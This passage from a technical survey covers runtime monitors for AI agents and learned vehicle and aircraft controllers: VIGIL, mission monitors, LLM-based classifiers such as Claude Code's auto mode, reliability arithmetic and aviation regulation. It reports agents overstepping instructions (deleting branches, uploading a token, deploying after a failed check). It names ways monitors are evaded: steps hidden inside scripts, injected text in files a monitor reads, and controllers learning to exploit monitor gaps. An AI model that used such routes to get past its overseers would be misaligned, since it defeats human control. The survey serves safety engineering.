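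The results for an agent that writes and runs code were less clear. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's programs did not contain the risk. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, or about one in six. The rules did worst on side-channel flaws, which leak secrets through clues such as running time, flagging only three of 25 programs.

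### Rules for a whole run

Later systems check the history of a run as well as the next action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need with a program for self-driving cars that finds moving objects in dashcam video. One step estimates the camera's own motion, and a later step uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The specification requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it. In one recorded run, each call looked normal, but the agent validated the format of the final result and not the estimate it depended on.

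Before each call takes effect, VIGIL does the following:

1. It converts the calls so far into a list of events, each with an action, named arguments, an outcome and a short record of the output.
2. It matches the rules to those events. "Validate an estimate before using it" becomes a condition on the particular estimate in this run.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the events with each rule.
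4. If they conflict, VIGIL blocks the call and reports which event broke the rule.

The rule language can forbid an action, require one action before another, or require a response within a given number of events. This limit is a deadline counted in events rather than milliseconds, and it lets VIGIL reach a verdict before the run ends. Without a limit, VIGIL has to wait until the end of the run to evaluate the rule.

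Li and colleagues tested four monitors on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

| Monitor | Violations detected (of 72) | Acceptable runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, a list of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The test favours VIGIL because its designers chose runs in which violations depend on the order of calls and on matching values. On two public test sets where a single call is usually enough to reveal a violation, VIGIL did only slightly better than the next-best system.

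Nearly half of the runs in the main test broke a rule, which also makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If only 100 of 10,000 runs broke a rule, VIGIL would detect about 96 of them. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 acceptable runs, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

In one case, VIGIL missed a violation because it recorded only the agent's call to a script, not the steps inside it. The script wrote an archive and immediately deleted the original, without the integrity check that the rules required in between. When the researchers removed the link between rules and the arguments of calls, so that VIGIL could no longer match values, detection fell from 96% to 64%.

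Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs that used published instruction packages for agents. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one case, a package from the data company Databricks included an instruction to stop if a command-line tool was out of date. The agent's version check failed, but the agent still tried to deploy software. Other alarms revealed faults in the specifications. One of NVIDIA's packages set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs.

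A monitor can also check a plan before the agent begins. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which converts an agent's plan into a state machine and tests it against rules about the order of steps. A later monitor could then use the approved plan as something like a schedule and compare the agent's actions with it. But an agent that adapts to what it finds will often need to change the plan, and each new version needs another check.

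### When the record is incomplete

VIGIL treats its record as complete, so an approval missing from the record counts as one that never happened. The same assumption is reasonable for a monitor wired to a 1553 bus, as long as it concerns only messages on that bus. But people may approve an agent's action by phone, and agents can act through systems that their monitor does not cover.

Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, therefore asks separately whether a required event appears in the record and whether the monitor could have seen it. The proposal draws on specification-based intrusion detection and cites a 2002 paper by Sekar and colleagues that combined state machines for network protocols with anomaly detection. Each expected event has an actor, an object, a trigger, a required order, a deadline and a source that must report it. This resembles an entry in a bus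 schedule, except that a trigger, rather than the clock, determines when the event is due. For example, a request to change the server makes an approval due, whenever that request comes.

Once an event is due, the monitor assigns it one of four states:

- **Observed:** a valid record matches the expectation.
- **Unobserved:** no record matches, although the necessary sources were working.
- **Violated:** reliable records show something that the rules forbid.
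- **Unknown:** the sources were not working properly, or the records leave the matter unresolved.

In the server example, a missing approval is "Unobserved" if the approval log was working and "Unknown" if it was down. The distinction helps an investigator avoid accusing an agent of skipping a step when the log failed. It helps less when a monitor must immediately allow or block a call. Blocking unknown cases stops legitimate work whenever a log fails, while allowing them gives an attacker a reason to disable the log. Brömme proposes a detector that leaves such decisions to a separate system, but reports no implementation or measurements.

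### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

Vehicles that accept high-level commands can also take actions that are allowed but wrong. For example, a car may drive safely past a stop it was supposed to make. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends runtime assurance to cover such failures. It specifies a mission by its required checkpoints, goal, restricted areas and remaining fuel budget.

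Before the car follows a command, the monitor predicts the car's next several states and tests whether, in each one, the car is safe from collisions and can still complete the mission. If either test fails, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

For example, suppose a car has fuel for 8 kilometres and needs 6 to reach its last checkpoint and then the goal. A command to take a detour that adds 3 kilometres endangers nobody, but it leaves the car a kilometre short. A collision monitor would accept the command, while a mission monitor can reject it before the car leaves its route.

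Tsai and Hariri tested this in a driving simulator with deliberately faulty commands, running each method 108 times. The faulty planner completed 44% of its missions without a monitor. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, which detected none of the mission faults. The mission monitor raised the success rate to 73% and cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31% to 15%.

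A simpler monitor that checked the mission rules only against the car's current state detected 41% of the faults, but the success rate stayed at 44%. By the time a rule was broken, it was often too late to save the mission. The look-ahead monitor detected 59% and used the fallback about five times per run, compared with 30 for the simpler monitor.

More than a quarter of missions still failed, partly because a car that slows down and stays in its lane may be safe without getting closer to its checkpoint. The monitor also had rules for exactly the kinds of faults that were tested. Most tests used a planner with hand-written rules, though a small additional test of 36 runs per method used a trained neural network.

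Such a monitor needs information about checkpoints and fuel in a form it can read. Zheng and colleagues argue that systems containing large AI models should expose this information through explicit interfaces. A vision model that outputs "pedestrian" should also give the location, how long the estimate is valid, the uncertainty and the conditions in which the model is reliable. It should also be able to report "unknown", so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

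The contracts recommended in the paper also state conditions that a monitor can test. If a position estimate is reliable only when the camera is clean and the light is good, the monitor can switch to a more cautious mode when either condition fails. ModelPlex similarly checks whether the world still matches the model behind a safety proof. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a tested system, and someone still has to find a reliable way to measure conditions such as good light.

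### Rules that a model writes

Writing rules for every tool and task takes a lot of work, so several systems have a language model draft them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model descriptions of the risks and a few examples. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code, but some covered only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For the robot, o1 turned a warning about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring. In the driving test, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of o1's driving rules limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane.

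The paper also reports 95.56% for the robot rules, but describes it in one place as the share of alarms that were correct and in another as the share of dangerous cases stopped. These are different measures, so the figure is hard to interpret.

VIGIL uses a language model to translate written instructions into rules, which ordinary software then enforces. The software rejects any rule that refers to actions or values absent from the run, but it cannot check whether a valid rule matches the intended meaning of the instructions. In one false alarm, the instructions restricted "bulk" calendar changes, but the model left the word "bulk" out of the rule, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

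An engineer can read, correct and test a drafted rule before anyone relies on it. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating models as assistants in this work and checking that their drafts are consistent, link to a system requirement and agree with observed behaviour. Engineers have less chance to check rules that are translated during the run, as they were in the VIGIL tests, where translation took about 4 of the 4.4 seconds per run. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse, which would save time and let someone review them.

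### Monitors that are models themselves

A language model can also judge actions directly. It doesn't need a complete list of rules, and it may recognise that opening a database to the internet is a poor fix for a timeout. Anthropic uses such a monitor, called auto mode, in its coding agent Claude Code. The company had recorded agents deleting remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token and trying to alter a production database. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode routes each tool call through a classifier instead of asking the user.

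gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's test results. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, or about nine of them, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The first stage alone missed fewer of the unwanted actions, 6.6%, but wrongly flagged 8.5% of the real calls. The second stage therefore removed most of the false alarms at the cost of more missed detections.

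Machine Heart reports that an independent test found a much higher miss rate, with auto mode missing 81% of the risky actions in 128 server-administration scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent had permission to do, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use. Many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, so a better model would not have caught them. VIGIL has a similar limitation with steps hidden inside a script, which a better rule would not catch.

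OpenAI uses a model to review the work of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the model reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison cannot reveal cases that both the employees and the model missed.

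Nobody can determine by inspection which behaviours a learned monitor allows. An engineer can inspect the four-state server monitor and determine what it will do with any sequence of calls, but has only test results for a classifier. The learned controller is hard to check for the same reason. A new version of the classifier may also allow different behaviours, even if its written instructions stay the same.

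A monitor that uses a language model to read an agent's output can also be attacked through that output, because the model may treat text in a document as an instruction. A range check on altitude does not have this weakness, since no reading can alter its formula. Brömme points out that an agent could write such text into a file it is allowed to create, and so attack the monitor without breaking a rule. The suggested defence is to isolate the model that reads the content and give it no power over the rules, the records or the final decision. This limits the damage, although a false judgement from that model may still influence the result.

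A learned monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learned model's own confidence cannot replace an independent check, because it "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". The system it describes, built by MSBAI for engineering and space operations, lets learned models propose actions but leaves decisions to fixed rules and validated physics software.

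That argument is strongest when a model judges itself or a closely related model. Different models may make different mistakes, so *Semantic Quorum Assurance* uses a panel of models with different designs and roles. In 500 scenarios inspired by real server changes, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds, depending on the risk.

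The benefit depends on how independent the errors are. If three models each wrongly approve 18.5% of unsafe changes and their errors are independent, they will all approve about 0.6% of them (0.185³). If they always make the same errors, the figure remains 18.5%. The published results leave out ambiguous scenarios, where models trained on similar text seem most likely to agree on the wrong answer.

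GURU avoids this problem where a trusted calculation exists, such as one that predicts whether two satellites will collide. No such calculation can determine whether a firewall change is a sensible response to a timeout. For decisions like this, fixed rules can block the changes that are never acceptable, and a person or a learned model has to judge the rest.

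## How much reliability does a monitor add, and what will aviation regulators accept?

Suppose a learned controller produces a hazardous output once in 10,000 flight hours, and its monitor misses 1% of these outputs. The monitor then misses one hazardous output per million hours. If every missed output is catastrophic, the rate of catastrophic failures is a thousand times aviation's target of one in a billion hours.

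Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where the target comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure. Limiting each kind to one in a billion hours keeps the expected total to about one over the life of the fleet. The controller and monitor above would by themselves cause about ten catastrophic failures in that time.

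To meet the target with the same controller, the monitor could miss only one hazardous output in 100,000. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test the monitor on about 300,000 hazardous outputs without a miss. The controller would have to run for 3 billion hours to produce that many, so engineers would have to create most of them artificially. The result would then depend on how closely the artificial outputs resemble the controller's own hazardous outputs.

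False alarms accumulate much faster because the monitor makes 50 decisions a second, or 180,000 an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the backup takes over unnecessarily about every 5.6 hours, or 54,000 times a year across the fleet of 100 aircraft. False alarms would probably cluster, though, because the aircraft's state hardly changes in the 20 milliseconds between decisions. If they came in one-second bursts of 50, the backup would take over unnecessarily about every 280 hours.

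Unneeded takeovers can also be dangerous. If one happens every 5.6 hours and more than one in 180 million ends in catastrophe, the takeovers alone will exceed the target.

### Why engineers cannot simply multiply the two rates

The opening calculation multiplied the controller's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate. That is correct only if the 1% is the monitor's miss rate on this controller's failures. A miss rate measured on other hazards may be far too low, because the situations that cause the controller to fail may also cause the monitor to miss the failure.

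For example, suppose one situation in 100 is hard, perhaps because of low sun. The controller fails in 10% of the hard situations and never in the others, and so does the monitor. Each therefore fails in one situation in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates suggests that both will fail together in one in a million. In fact, they fail together in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often. This happens even though, within the hard situations, neither failure makes the other more likely.

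The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor fails) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the situations that are difficult for one are also difficult for the other. It is 0.000099 in the example, so it accounts for nearly all the joint failures. Engineers rarely know its value for a real system. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently, although using more than one program still brought considerable benefits on average.

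### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating the probability that the second component contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often the component fails. They call a component without such a fault "perfect", and one simple enough for this to be credible "possibly perfect".

The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. A second system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

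Let *f* be the probability that the complex system fails when it has to act, and *q* the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. A failure therefore requires the complex system to fail and the simple one to be imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
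3. Imperfection is a permanent property of the design. Knowing that the simple system has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether the complex one will fail on this occasion, so the two probabilities can multiply.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ *f* × *q*.

The multiplication is valid here because *q* does not vary between situations. The drawback is the pessimistic second step, which gives an imperfect system no credit.

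Assessors may still have doubts that affect both systems, such as whether the engineers understood the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *c* for these common causes, which gives a bound of *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f* × *q*. With *c* = 1 in 100,000, *f* = 1 in 1,000 and *q* = 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from *c*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the argument to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

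A monitored aircraft controller works continuously, so the formula uses rates per hour:

missed-failure rate ≤ *m* + *f* × *q*.

Here *f* is the controller's rate of hazardous outputs, *q* is the probability that the monitor misses one, and *m* is the rate of missed failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, formally verified component. Even with the best of these values and no shared faults, a controller that fails once in 10,000 hours leaves up to one missed failure in 100 million hours, ten times the target. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the controller can fail only once in a million hours to meet the target. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million representative test hours without a hazardous output, compared with 30,000 hours for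 a controller that fails once in 10,000 hours. Testing would have to start again if the controller were retrained.

The term *m* can matter more than the reliability of either component. If a shared sensor gives both the controller and the monitor a dangerous false value once in 10 million hours, the system misses the target by a factor of 100, however good the monitor is.

The bound also averages two very different cases. With *f* at 1 in 10,000 hours and *q* at 1 in 1,000, there is a 99.9% chance that the monitor misses only shared faults, and a 0.1% chance that it has a flaw that may make it miss every hazardous output. Every aircraft in the fleet would have the same flaw.

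The argument doesn't require the controller to be conventional software, so it can apply to a neural network. But the monitor must have some chance of being perfect. A monitor that is known to miss 1% of hazards is certainly imperfect, so *q* is 1 and the monitor adds no reliability under the formula. This rules out most learned monitors, including the classifiers that check AI agents' actions. A short arithmetic check derived from a proof, like those that ModelPlex produces, is a much better candidate.

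Training could also undermine the third step. If engineers train a controller with its monitor switched on, the controller may learn to exploit any gap in the monitor, and the gap would then make the controller's failures more likely. Training the controller without the monitor avoids this particular problem.

### What a perfect monitor can still get wrong

Littlewood and Rushby use a similar formula for unneeded alarms. Their rate is at most the contribution of shared mechanisms plus *r* × *q*₂, where *q*₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause unneeded alarms, and *r* is the rate at which a monitor with such a fault raises them. The formula omits the controller's reliability because only the monitor can raise an alarm. If an unneeded alarm has serious consequences, *q*₂ may have to be as low as one in a million, but it can be higher if testing shows that *r* is small.

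A monitor can follow its rule correctly and still report a failure that hasn't happened. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. But the aircraft was stalling repeatedly and really was rolling that fast. The alarm caused an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

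Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably wrong for the task, because high roll rates are poor evidence of a broken bus and a reset can do great harm. A rule may match the danger it is meant to detect in some situations but not in others, so they treat the match as a question of reliability and exclude it from the claim that the monitor is perfect. The worst-case braking monitor described earlier could likewise be perfect by their definition and still take over unnecessarily.

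Trying to avoid unneeded alarms can cause a system to miss necessary ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings, since the fuel computers had more sensor data.

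They would have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks. An uneven distribution would have appeared much earlier in the flight, and checking for it would seldom cause a false alarm. More broadly, they recommend taking a monitor's rules from the aircraft's safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. A component's requirements are a worse source because critical software usually meets them, even when the requirements are wrong.

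### How more training can weaken a monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) reports that a better controller can make its monitor less effective. The researchers simulated an automated car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that triggered emergency action. In some cases, further training made the controller safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe. They describe the work as an initial exploration.

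An invented example shows how this is possible:

| | Before more training | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous outputs per million hours | 100 | 20 |
| Detected by the monitor | 95 | 12 |
| Missed by the monitor | 5 | 8 |
| Share detected | 95% | 60% |

The controller has become five times safer, while the monitor has not changed. However, the monitor would have caught most of the errors that the controller no longer makes. The controller also makes a few new errors that the monitor misses.

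A monitor that is perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense would not have this problem, because it detects every hazardous output, whatever mixture the controller produces. Any other monitor's detection rate applies to only one version of the controller, so engineers need to measure it again after each round of training. The measurement also takes longer as the controller improves. Collecting 100 natural failures takes 1 million hours for the first version in the table and 5 million for the second.

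### Four requirements for a monitor

Goodloe and Pike propose four requirements that a monitor must meet to benefit the system it watches. They wrote these for conventional avionics, and some are harder to satisfy with learned controllers.

**Functionality.** The monitor must not change what the system does unless the system violates its specification. A simple switch can meet this requirement if the specification requires the aircraft to stay in recoverable states. The Guardrails system tested on the X-62A does not strictly meet it, because it always mixes at least a little of the backup's command into the pilot's. Control-barrier filters also start correcting commands before the vehicle reaches a boundary, so their designers have to include the correction in the specification.

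The monitor must not make a working system miss its deadlines. A 50 Hz controller has 20 milliseconds per cycle. If it took as long as the slowest ACAS Xu evaluation, a monitor on the same processor would have only 4 milliseconds left. A monitor that simulates the backup controller's whole manoeuvre may therefore need its own processor.

**Reliability.** The system must be at least as reliable with the monitor as without it. Goodloe and Pike allow faults in the monitor to affect the system if the monitor prevents more failures than it causes. With the figures at the start of this section, the monitor prevents 99 of every 100 hazardous outputs, assuming the backup always succeeds. The monitor is worth having if fewer than about one in 1,800 unneeded takeovers ends in catastrophe. If the controller failed only once in a million hours, that limit would tighten to one in 180,000, so a monitor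 that helps a less reliable controller could make this one less safe.

**Certifiability.** Adding the monitor should not require major changes to the system's code, because such changes could force engineers to repeat the whole evaluation. A monitor outside a neural network easily meets this requirement because it leaves the weights unchanged, but retraining the network to suit its monitor violates it by producing a different controller. The driving study shows that changing the controller can also invalidate the evidence about the monitor.

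Goodloe and Pike connect the last requirement to Rushby's idea of "runtime certification", in which monitors collect part of the evidence of correctness during operation. This appeals to developers of learned controllers, who have trouble producing the usual evidence beforehand. But it relies on the monitors being free of faults, so it moves much of the certification work to them.

### Can a monitor earn credit with a regulator?

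For conventional software, aircraft guidelines have allowed a monitor to reduce the assurance required of the component it watches. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that a system needing Level A assurance, the highest level, could combine a Level C main component with a Level A monitor, though the requirements for Level C were still substantial.

Littlewood and Rushby cite a more cautious position paper, in which certification specialists from authorities in Europe and the Americas doubted that any amount of careful development could justify enough confidence in a single complex program. The specialists recommended fault tolerance or simple design as additional protection. On that view, a monitor addresses the doubts that remain after full assurance, so adding one leaves less room to reduce that assurance.

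It is unsettled whether a learned component can benefit from the same exchange. One principle of EASA's approach, described in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, is that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system (EASA, 2026). An aircraft with a trusted monitor and backup relies less on its neural network, so a developer could argue that less evidence about the network is needed.

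EASA's only explicit concession is that tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone verifies their outputs fully and independently. This might cover a program that drafts a maintenance plan for an engineer to check, but EASA does not extend the concession to controllers on board. Even if it did, a runtime monitor's check would probably not count as full verification, because it shows only that a command is permitted, not that it is right.

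According to the same paper, introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and there should be evidence that the AI system itself performs its function safely and reliably, including robustness tests and monitoring of its performance in service. The paper also states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, which matters for designs that use a safety pilot as the backup.

EASA's binding rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the first proposal would initially limit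 how critical an AI system may be and bar safety-related systems from learning continuously in operation. The ban on continuous learning would exclude designs like Neural Simplex, which retrains its network in use. The effect of the criticality limit may depend on whether EASA judges a controller's criticality with or without its monitor.

Many of the controllers described earlier use techniques that EASA has only recently begun to address. Its draft guidance of June 2026 added reinforcement learning, the method behind several of the drone controllers, and "advanced automation", in which a system operates with little or no human intervention (EASA 2026). The draft was open for comment until 12 August. It prepares for later rules and does not approve any controller.

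The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly developing a process standard for airborne AI. Grosvenor and colleagues interpret these documents and EASA's guidance as all recommending that a learned component sit behind an independently designed monitor, within hard limits and under human supervision. Their company sells a system built on that pattern, so they have a commercial interest in this interpretation.

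Even if they are right, regulators could require a monitor without accepting less evidence about the learned component in return. Grosvenor and colleagues also describe the aviation guidance and the draft standard as placing learned components in a development process with independent verification. That suggests the monitor would add to the assurance required of the network itself rather than replace part of it. They acknowledge that a roadmap, a concept paper and an unfinished standard do not amount to a single certification regime.

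In September 2026, the FAA introduced its first use of AI in managing airspace, software that supports existing traffic management systems. It avoided the question by leaving air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. That arrangement cannot work for a flight controller that issues 50 commands a second, because no person could approve each one before it takes effect.
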